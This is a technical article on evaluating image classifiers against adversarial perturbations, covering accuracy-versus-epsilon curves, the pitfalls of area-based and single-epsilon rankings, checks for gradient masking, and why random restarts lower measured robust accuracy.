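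Risse and colleagues found a change of slope that fits this description in two MMR + AT networks, one for MNIST digits and one for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Both networks were trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, and both curves bend at about that value. They say only that this "could be a sign of overfitting", and they report no bend for the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks in the same plot.

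A more direct check is to train with the same method at two different ε and see whether each model is the more accurate one at the ε it was trained with. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) report this comparison for four methods on CIFAR-10 in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. FAT is a form of adversarial training that stops each attack early, and AWP adds small changes to the network's weights during training. The attack is GAMA, a gradient-based attack similar to PGD.

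| Method | Training ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.4% | 15.2% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.7% | 22.9% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 19.7% |
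| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.9% | 15.9% |

For PGD training and FAT, each model beats the others at its own training ε. The two PGD-trained networks are only 2.4 points apart at 8/255, but one is 16 points better on clean images and the other is 11 points better at 16/255. Someone who saw only the 8/255 results would miss this tradeoff.

Training TRADES and AWP at 16/255, by contrast, makes both worse at every ε, including 16/255, so a larger training ε doesn't simply move the strong part of the curve to the right. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to changes of 16/255 that make an image look like another class, such as a frog that comes to look partly like a deer. Training then forces the network to keep classifying the image as a frog, which conflicts with what it learns from ordinary pictures of deer.

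### How much do rankings move?

We need more than four or five networks to judge whether crossings are common. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested 30 published defences, 20 on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They ran AutoAttack at ten values of ε and ranked the defences at each value. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places in the ranking over the range of ε. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places.

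Rank is a crude measure of these changes when models have similar accuracy. In the ℓ2 results at ε = 0.5, using the authors' own attacks, the model in eighth place has 66.7% accuracy and the model in thirteenth has 62.7%, so a change of four percentage points can move a model five places. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, first and second place differ by only one image in 1,000.

Crossings at larger ε also seem to be rare under ℓ∞. Scionis and colleagues observed only one ℓ∞ pair, on ImageNet, that changes order beyond the usual test value. If that is the only one, most of the reordering among the ImageNet models must happen below 4/255 or among models that are practically tied. Other crossings must exist, because one ImageNet model leads another by 54.1% to 51.3% at 4/255 but has a smaller area under its curve, so the other model must lead at some smaller or larger ε.

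Comparing the ranking at a single ε with a ranking by area under the whole curve shows how much the single-ε ranking leaves out. For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the two rankings are close. Excluding three models that tie at 0%, no model's rank by area is more than two places from its rank at 8/255. The top three at 8/255, with accuracies of 67.9%, 67.8% and 66.7%, are also the top three by area, although the third moves up to first. Choosing a model from the 8/255 ranking would have worked about as well as using the whole curve.

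Under ℓ2 the picture changes:

| CIFAR-10 model | Trained against | Accuracy at ℓ2 ε = 0.5 | Rank at 0.5 | Rank by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 15 | 7 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 8 |
| C20 | ℓ∞ | 68.2% | 7 | 11 |

C9 is more than 11 points behind C19 at ε = 0.5 but overtakes it at a larger ε. The largest changes in rank come from models trained against different norms, which is probably why the ℓ∞ ranking changes less. Models with ℓ∞ training take the first eleven places in that ranking, both at ε = 8/255 and by area. A single ε therefore seems a reasonable guide for comparing models trained against the same kind of attack at a similar strength, but it is a poor one when the training norm or training ε differs. The models in Risse and colleagues' comparison also differ in training method.

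### Replacing the curve with its area

The obvious way to rank models without choosing an ε is to use the area under the curve. Scionis and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{AUREC}(f) = \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho(\varepsilon; f)\, d\varepsilon$$

To compare defences, they first construct an imaginary best model. For each image they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves, and they call the resulting curve the defence frontier. They set ε_max to the point where this frontier reaches zero. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model is its area as a share of the frontier's:

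$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\mathrm{AUREC}(f)}{\mathrm{AUREC}(\text{frontier})}$$

Suppose the pool contains only A and B from the first example, and we match their distances in the order listed. The larger distance for each input is then 0, 1, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. The frontier's area is the mean of these, 7.1/255. A has an area of 6.5/255 and B has 5.2/255, so their DOI scores are 92% and 73%. Adding a third model with a distance of 10/255 on every input raises the frontier's area to 11.2/255 and lowers the scores to 58% and 46%, although A and B haven't changed.

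Their order hasn't changed either, because every model in the pool has the same denominator. Every curve has reached zero by ε_max, so the area under each one equals the model's mean distance. The DOI ranking is therefore a ranking by mean distance, a measure years older than DOI, and it has the weaknesses of a mean.

One of these is that large distances strongly affect the area. A's lead over B comes entirely from the inputs at 9, 12 and 20. If we stop the integral at 8/255, A's area is 4.8/255 and B's is still 5.2/255, so B leads. Going without a reference ε still involves a choice of ε, because it gives every ε up to ε_max equal weight. On CIFAR-10 that range extends well past 8/255, at which the best models still classify about two thirds of the images correctly. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small changes or large ones,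 and they advise choosing according to which matters for the intended use.

As an extreme case, a program that calls every picture a truck is right on 10% of CIFAR-10, and no change to a picture alters its answer, so its curve is flat at 10%. Since no ℓ∞ change can exceed 255/255, the area under its curve up to that limit is 25.5/255, almost four times A's. Ranking by mean distance would therefore place this program above A.

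Researchers who work with certified robustness have already gone through this. Their equivalent of the area is the average certified radius (ACR), where the radius R(x) is the distance within which a proof guarantees that the label won't change:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ is classified correctly}]$$

The average certified radius (ACR) counts misclassified inputs as zero, so *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) uses it as a single measure of both accuracy and robustness. But *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a classifier that always predicts the same label can reach an arbitrarily high ACR if the certification uses enough samples.

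Sun and colleagues study randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image many times and takes the most common label. If that label has probability p, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This function rises steeply near p = 1, so raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. On hard images, the training methods with the best ACR did worse than plain training with noise. Sun and colleagues then trained a model by dropping the hard images and concentrating on the easy ones, and it achieved the highest ACR yet on CIFAR-10.

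Of ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed the best results in this area with their own customised models, seven based the claim on average certified radius (ACR) alone, although their certified accuracy was not better at every radius. Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of p over the test images instead, which amounts to publishing the whole curve.

The DOI has the same tendency, but it isn't clear that its bias is the same size, since ordinary attack distances don't include the steep Φ⁻¹. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) adds that a mean distance depends on which test examples are sampled, because easy inputs tend to have larger distances than hard ones.

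### The case for one fixed epsilon

The best-known practical case for a fixed ε is RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) describes more than 120 evaluations under the same rules. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ε is 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2; for ImageNet, it is 4/255 under ℓ∞.

Accuracy curves can cross, which is a reason for everyone to agree on ε beforehand. Otherwise, researchers can pick an ε at which their model wins, and readers may never find out that it loses at others. A shared ε also makes results comparable across papers, which they were not when each group used its own settings.

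A fixed ε also defines what a defence has to achieve. Someone who trains a network to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 makes a testable claim, and the network's failure at 30/255 doesn't refute it. Croce and colleagues repeat two criticisms of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC: it tested defences against threats they weren't trained for, and it used excessively large changes. They chose limits from the literature at which the true label of every normal image should stay the same, so that any misclassification in the test is a real error.

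Measuring accuracy at many epsilons also takes a lot of compute. Scionis and colleagues counted almost 6,700 AutoAttack queries per image for one of the strongest CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 alone. Running AutoAttack at ten epsilons for every new model would require many more, even if later runs skipped the images on which earlier runs had succeeded. A leaderboard also has to rank models, which requires a single number.

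Saving compute is a weaker reason to test at a single epsilon than it was in 2021. The largest combination of minimum-norm attacks that Scionis and colleagues tested gives the whole curve with 12,000 queries per image. That is less than twice as many as AutoAttack used for one point on the same model, though AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at 8/255.

The requirement that the true label stay the same justifies only an upper limit on ε. If no change of 8/255 alters the label, then no change of 2/255 or 4/255 does either, and errors at those values are just as real. Risse and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no stated reasons for the particular values in common use. A fixed ε prevents researchers from picking the value that favors their model, but they can still train the model for that value. Among the PGD-trained networks above, the one trained at 8/255 ranks first on a leaderboard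 at 8/255, which does not show that its accuracy falls to 15.8% at 16/255.

A benchmark can keep ε = 8/255 for its official ranking, with the same attack and images for every model, and plot the full curve next to it. Dong and colleagues recommend making curves the main form of evaluation. If one model's curve is above another's at every ε, readers can see that the single number was enough to rank them. If the curves cross, readers can compare the models at the ε values that matter to them.

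### Choosing the range of epsilon

The range should start at zero, since some models pay for robustness with a large loss of clean accuracy. The upper end is harder to choose. Risse and colleagues suggest looking at the data and asking how far apart images of different classes are. In samples from several datasets, they measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two examples with different labels:

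| Dataset | Smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes | Half that distance | An ε in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.031 (8/255) |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.016 (4/255) |

For the closest pair of images with different labels, a classifier has to trade accuracy for robustness once ε reaches half the distance between them. Risse and colleagues put this point at the full distance. But at half the distance, the average of the two images is already within ε of both, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for one of them. For traffic signs, this happens at about 9/255, so the 8/255 customary for CIFAR-10 would already be close to the limit, and an ε of 0.3, which is reasonable for MNIST, would make no sense. These figures concern only the closest pair in each sample, and most images are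 farther from any image with a different label.

Distances between classes also set too high a limit on epsilon, because a picture can stop looking like a frog long before it matches any photograph of a deer. On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues consider changes of 8/255 imperceptible. At 16/255, some attacked images look partly like another class, while others look unchanged. At 32/255, the changes are obvious and often alter the label a person would give, and the authors consider robustness at that size practically irrelevant.

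At an epsilon of around 16/255, gradient attacks on an adversarially trained network tend to produce images that really resemble the wrong class, so the network may be marked wrong for giving the answer a person would give. The curve can therefore understate the robustness of such a network in this range. Addepalli and colleagues deal with this by also using Square, a random-search attack that uses no gradients and tends to leave the apparent class intact. Their network, PGD-trained at 8/255, has 15.8% accuracy at 16/255 under GAMA and 26.5% under Square. Some of the difference is probably due to images whose class has changed and some to Square being a weaker attack, but these two results aren't enough to separate the effects.

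The part of the curve from 0 to 8/255 is therefore the most trustworthy for comparing CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞. The part up to 16/255 is informative if someone looks at the attacked images. A crossing at 38/255, like the one between TRADES and PGD training, is not a good reason to prefer either model. Running the attack at such large ε is still useful, because the results can reveal whether the attack is working.

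## What does the curve's shape say about the attack?

At a large enough ε we know roughly how low the true accuracy has to be, so we can use that part of the curve to test the attack. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 can turn every picture into the same plain grey one. The classifier gives that grey picture a single label, which is correct for only one class. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 can't be above 10%. At ε = 1 the attacker can turn any picture into any other, so accuracy must be zero unless the model gives every picture the same label.

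If an attack leaves accuracy at 40% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, it has missed changes that would fool the model on at least 30% of the images, and it has probably missed some at smaller ε too. In practice, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing well before 0.5. Carlini and colleagues note that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 (51/255) makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, although people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3.

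### Checks on the curve

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε for any new defence, because the plot helps with several basic checks on the attack:

- Attack success should rise with ε. If it falls, the attack at the larger ε has missed changes that it had already found at the smaller one.
- The axis should extend until the attack succeeds on every image. An attacker with no limit can simply replace the image with a picture of something else, so an attack that still fails is not working properly.
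- Iterative attacks such as PGD should beat single-step attacks such as FGSM. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each step and can correct its course. If FGSM does better, the iterative attack is probably stuck or taking steps that are too large.
- White-box attacks should beat gradient-free attacks, which use only the model's outputs. A white-box attacker can run any gradient-free attack as well, so knowing more can't be a disadvantage.

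The second check exposed a problem with a speech-recognition defence that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. In the defence's original evaluation, the attack could make changes of any size, but it still sometimes failed to fool the detector. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version of the attack, which succeeded every time with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended system.

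Comparing PGD with a gradient-free attack requires checking individual images, because averages can hide the ones that only the gradient-free attack breaks. Suppose PGD breaks 600 of 1,000 images and a gradient-free attack breaks 550, including 80 that PGD missed. PGD has the higher success rate, but measured accuracy should be 32% instead of 40%. Carlini and colleagues advise looking at such images to learn why the gradient attack failed on them. They also warn that gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries and do badly against models that behave randomly, so a weak gradient-free attack makes this check too easy to pass.

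### Gradient masking

These checks mainly look for gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although harmful changes still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They bypassed six of those completely and the seventh partially. They list failures of the same four checks as warning signs, and add a fifth sign, that random sampling finds harmful changes where a gradient attack finds none. To test for this, they suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within ε.

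Masking can come from the model's design, because some defences contain an operation that has no useful gradient. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues tested keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss has flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, and the gradient describes only the stretch where the image currently is. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image. The adversarially trained version of the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% at 8/255, and this attack reduced it to 0.16%.

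Some other defences add fresh random noise on each run, which makes the gradient from any single run unreliable. Others pass the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. Training alone can also cause masking. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a network trained only against FGSM, which can learn gradients that point in unhelpful directions near each training image.

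### Plateaus, late falls and rises

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of what masking does to a curve. The paper reports attacks on undefended networks that decide whether a bubble on a ballot paper is blank or filled in. The test used 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that the network under attack had classified correctly beforehand, so every curve starts at 100%.

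They ran Auto-PGD with two losses. The first was cross-entropy, the usual choice, which depends on the probability the network gives to the correct label. The second was the difference between the network's two logits, the raw scores it converts to probabilities. The training data was either clear bubbles alone or clear bubbles plus ambiguous marks.

| Network and training data | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
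|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | Raw scores | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small network, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| | Raw scores | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
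| | Raw scores | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Raw scores | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem to rounding. For one image, ResNet-20's raw scores were 49.2 for the correct label and −48.6 for the wrong one. The wrong label's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to exactly 0 and the correct label's probability to exactly 1. The gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to the difference between these probabilities and the ideal ones, which are also 0 and 1, so the gradient was zero and PGD didn't move the image. For a similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the gradient was tiny but not zero, which is enough for an attack that uses only its sign. The raw-score loss avoids the problem because it skips the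 conversion to probabilities.

The accuracy curve for the small network trained with ambiguous marks levels off at 50%. In a separate test with PGD, 498 of 500 filled bubbles gave this network a zero gradient at the first step, while none of 500 blank ones did. The attack can therefore make the network classify blank bubbles as filled, but it has no gradient to follow on almost all the filled ones, and a larger ε doesn't change that.

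When the same network is trained only on clear bubbles, its accuracy falls late in the curve. At an epsilon of 64/255, accuracy is still 100% under the attack that uses cross-entropy, but 58.4% under the one that uses the raw-score loss. Up to that point, the cross-entropy curve alone would look like a very robust model's.

ResNet-20's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rises from 16.8% at ε = 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255, though its true accuracy is zero at both. VGG-16's falls to zero at 64/255 and then rises to 45.3%. A likely reason is that the attack takes larger steps at larger ε, which can move an image into a region where the gradient is zero. If each image that the attack fools at one ε were also counted as fooled at every larger ε, ResNet-20's curve would stay at or below 16.8% from 4/255 on. That estimate is better, but it hides the rise that warns of a failing attack, so the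 separate result for each ε is worth keeping too.

### Innocent explanations

A plateau can be a real property of the classifier. Mahmood and colleagues also tested a linear classifier, trained with ambiguous marks, whose accuracy was 50.0% at 4/255, still 49.9% at 32/255, and zero at 64/255. Both losses gave the same figures. A linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, and moving every pixel in the direction of the gradient's sign is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack, so the attack is unlikely to have missed any adversarial examples. The plateau occurs because blank bubbles are close to this classifier's decision boundary and filled ones are far from it.

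Too few steps can also flatten a curve. With a fixed 20 steps of 2/255, an attack that starts at the original image gives the same result at every ε from 40/255 upwards. Doubling the steps would move the start of this plateau to 80/255. If the plateau instead comes from zero gradients at the starting image, doubling the steps changes nothing, because the attack never moves.

At small ε, the same shortage of steps can look like robustness. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that combines several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong labels. The original evaluation reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, using ten steps of ε/10, just enough to move a pixel value from its original level to the limit. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 then reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%, after which more steps made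 no difference. The original attack had stopped too early, and Tramèr and colleagues had seen nothing in the training method that should cause masking.

A curve may also stay above zero because the range of ε tested is too short. Mahmood and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 defence with a robust accuracy of 70.7%, so a curve that stops at 8/255 with 60% accuracy isn't suspicious in itself. If each ε gets its own random search, a rise in accuracy of a few images in 1,000 may be chance, but a rise of 48 points like ResNet-20's can't be.

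### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow's *Adversarial Logit Pairing* proposed adding a term to adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's raw scores for a clean image and for its attacked version. On ImageNet they reported 27.9% accuracy at ε = 16/255, compared with 3.9% for their version of ordinary adversarial training. They used targeted attacks, which each aim at a particular wrong label, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed just by making the network confuse two similar breeds of dog.

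The attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move at most 20/255 in total. The permitted interval at ε = 16/255 is 32/255 wide, so an attack from a random starting point couldn't always reach the far side.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the models that Kannan and colleagues had released, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They first increased the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100, which greatly reduced accuracy. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged, for up to 1,000 steps. At an epsilon of 16/255, this attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

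Engstrom and colleagues plotted both kinds of attack for ε from 0 to 16/255, on the defended network and an undefended one. Both networks had roughly 0% accuracy by ε = 16/255, but attacks on the defended network took more steps to converge. Plots of the loss around individual images suggest that this is because logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image, making it harder for an attack to increase the loss.

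Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different models, which they had not released. The two figures are therefore not a before and after for the same network. (*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) covers the same family of defences, with many restarts.)

An accuracy of 27.9% at 16/255 is possible, and this ε is too small for the grey-picture argument to apply. The number of steps revealed the problem. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often, which takes little compute at any single ε.

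### Curves that look right but are too high

A curve can fall steadily to zero and still be badly wrong at intermediate values of epsilon. Suppose an attack on the ten inputs from the first section always finds a harmful change twice as large as necessary. The measured distances are then 0, 2, 4, 6, 10, 12, 14, 18, 24 and 40, in units of 1/255. The curve still falls to zero without rising, but at 8/255 it gives 60% accuracy when the true figure is 30%.

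The same thing happened with Twins, another ballot network. With the cross-entropy loss, its accuracy was 24.3% at 4/255 and zero at every larger ε that Mahmood and colleagues tried, so the curve looked normal. But with the raw-score loss, accuracy at 4/255 was only 1.1%.

A falling curve can also make researchers too confident in a defence. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues tested combines many networks using error-correcting codes. The paper introducing it reported that accuracy dropped rapidly towards zero as ε grew, and cited this as evidence that the defence didn't rely on gradient masking. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, about four times the 10% limit for ten equally common classes. The cause was a numerically unstable sequence of logarithms and exponentials. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable steps and changed the loss, which cut accuracy at ε = 0.031 from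 the reported 57% to below 20%. Aiming at each wrong label in turn and repeating the attack from five starting points cut it to below 5%.

They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences in their study, including that one. Nearly all the original papers had already included adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so an evaluator can't rely on a standard attack to be sure that the middle of the curve is right.

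A later defence passed an even more persuasive test at large ε. "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines predictions from several layers of a network and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. When its authors ran an attack with no limit on a blank image and aimed for "cat", the result had cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were useful. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8%. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then strengthened the attack in stages, using 100 test images:

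| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Changes computed on a copy with a simpler averaging rule | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing the rule that combines the layers' predictions, which was masking the gradients. With only 100 images, small differences could be sampling error, but a 50-point drop is far too large to be explained that way.

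Zhang and colleagues also used a test that can expose a weak attack at moderate ε. The evaluator retrains the last layer of the network so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. A sound attack should nearly always find one, but the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

Masking can also get worse as ε grows, so passing a check at one ε doesn't rule it out at larger ones. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. At ε = 16/255, an attack that used approximate gradients from a substitute network sometimes beat white-box PGD, which used the real gradients.

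Passing every check is therefore weaker evidence than failing one. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs as conclusive, although some cases of masking don't show them. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still finds no single procedure that handles masking across deterministic models, randomized models, multimodal models and AI agents.

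Errors in attack code can also make a curve too low. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report used an attack with a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages a change could be as large as k × 8/255, so the attack succeeded using changes larger than the defence claimed to resist. For the corrected version, they saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to evaluate them against the original images and the original defence.

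## Why do restarts lower measured accuracy?

Restarts lower measured accuracy because the starting point of a PGD run determines which local maximum of the loss it climbs toward, and the model may misclassify the input at only some of these maxima.

Suppose the attacker can change only one pixel value, by anything from −8 to +8. The loss has a low peak at −5, where the model still classifies the image correctly, a valley at +3, and a high peak at +6, where the model is wrong. With small steps, a run reaches the high peak only if it starts above +3; otherwise it ends at the low peak. A uniformly random start lands above +3 with probability 5/16, or 31%, so five random starts have an 85% chance of producing at least one misclassification. A run that starts from the original value, 0, always ends at the low peak, and more steps don't help because it stays there.

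Larger steps could carry the run across the valley, so the chance of success depends on the attack's settings as well as the image, the model and ε.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* notes that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against models trained for robustness. One run often fools an ordinary network on nearly every image, so further runs can lower its measured accuracy only slightly.

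The original image can be a particularly bad place to start an attack. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the loss around MNIST digits for a network trained with adversarial logit pairing. The loss had a local peak at the original image, so PGD might make little progress from exactly there. The network still resisted most attacks from 10,000 random starts, so a peak at the original image doesn't prove that a defence is weak.

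### Final losses over thousands of starts

Mądry and colleagues studied these peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until the loss stopped rising. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The loss halfway between two peaks was lower than at either peak, but still much higher than at a random point.

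For any one image, PGD's final losses were close together across restarts, with no extreme outliers, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find local maxima with much higher loss than PGD does, but they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

Restarts can lower measured accuracy even when the final losses are similar, because a small difference in loss can decide the label. If a model assigns nearly all of its probability to two labels, it misclassifies the image when the correct label's probability drops below about 50%, which is a loss of about 0.69. If the final losses range from 0.66 to 0.72, some runs cause a misclassification and others don't. If they range from 0.30 to 0.36, even many restarts are unlikely to help, and if they range from 1.50 to 1.56, one run is enough. When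 losses are this concentrated, restarts matter only for images whose range includes the loss at which the label changes.

Other networks have a much wider spread. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD 10,000 times on each of the first 16 MNIST test images, at ε = 0.3, against a network trained with clean logit pairing. This defence penalises differences between the raw scores for different unaltered images. They plotted a histogram of the final losses for each image and marked the value −ln(0.1), about 2.3. At that loss the correct digit has a probability of 10% and the other nine share 90%, so at least one of them has 10% or more. Above the mark the model must be wrong. (It can also be wrong below it. A probability of 40% for the correct digit and 60% for one other gives a loss of only 0.92.)

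For some of the images, PGD reached a high loss only from a good starting point, because the loss surface around them had many local maxima. Restarts alone lowered this network's measured accuracy by 25 points. A new defence may also have made the loss surface bumpier, so it is not safe to assume that PGD will reach similar losses from different starting points, as it did in the experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

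### The formula for several runs

Let pᵢ be the probability that one run breaks input i. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same image, the only chance element is the starting point, so pᵢ is the share of starting points from which the attack succeeds. If the starting points are independent, the input survives R runs with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴿ. For M inputs, the expected measured accuracy is

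$$A(R) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-p_i)^R$$

An input that the classifier already gets wrong has pᵢ = 1.

The table applies the formula to 100 inputs split into four groups and shows how many in each group survive on average. Entries are rounded.

| Inputs | pᵢ | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
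| 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Accuracy | | 55.9% | 41.2% | 33.7% | 30.0% |

Going from one run to ten lowers accuracy by almost 15 points, nearly all of it from the inputs with pᵢ = 0.2. The next 90 runs lower it by 7.5 points, mostly from the inputs with pᵢ = 0.01.

How much restarts lower accuracy depends on how the attack's successes are spread across inputs, as well as on its average success rate. One run breaks 44.1% of the inputs on average, but accuracy after ten runs is still 41.2% because the successes are concentrated on the easy inputs. If each input had the same 44.1% chance of being broken in every run, accuracy after ten runs would be 0.559¹⁰, or 0.3%.

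With enough runs, accuracy settles at the share of inputs for which pᵢ is zero, which can be higher than the true robust accuracy. Some of the 30 remaining inputs may have harmful changes that PGD can't reach from any practical number of starts, for instance because the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A random start could itself land on a harmful change, but if each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has to move in a particular direction, the probability of getting them all right is 2⁻³⁰⁷², about 1 in 10⁹²⁵.

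The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the code resets the random seed before each run, every run starts from the same point and restarts have no effect. An attack that chooses its next starting point based on earlier results needs a different formula, because its chance of success changes from run to run.

### Why a flat stretch can mislead

Accuracy can stop falling for several restarts while it is still well above its final value. Evaluators often add restarts until accuracy stops falling and report the last figure as final, which can make it too high. In the example above, average accuracy after 20 runs is 38.4%, more than eight points above the value it eventually reaches, but there is a 57% chance that the next five runs break no new input.

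Flat stretches can be much longer. Suppose the ten hardest breakable inputs have pᵢ = 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Average accuracy is then 40.0% after 30 runs, 39.9% after 100 and 39.0% after 1,000, which looks like convergence. It falls to 33.7% after 10,000 runs and 30.0% after 100,000. A flat stretch shows only that few of the surviving inputs have a pᵢ large enough to matter over the next batch of runs.

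Accuracy that barely falls when an attack takes more steps can still fall substantially when restarts are added. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing a PGD attack to 100 steps, without restarts, lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach then attacked the network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. He used a subset of 1,000 test images, so the choice of images could account for a point or two of the difference, but probably not all of it. The extra steps had brought each run closer to the local maximum of the loss it was already approaching, without letting it reach a different one.

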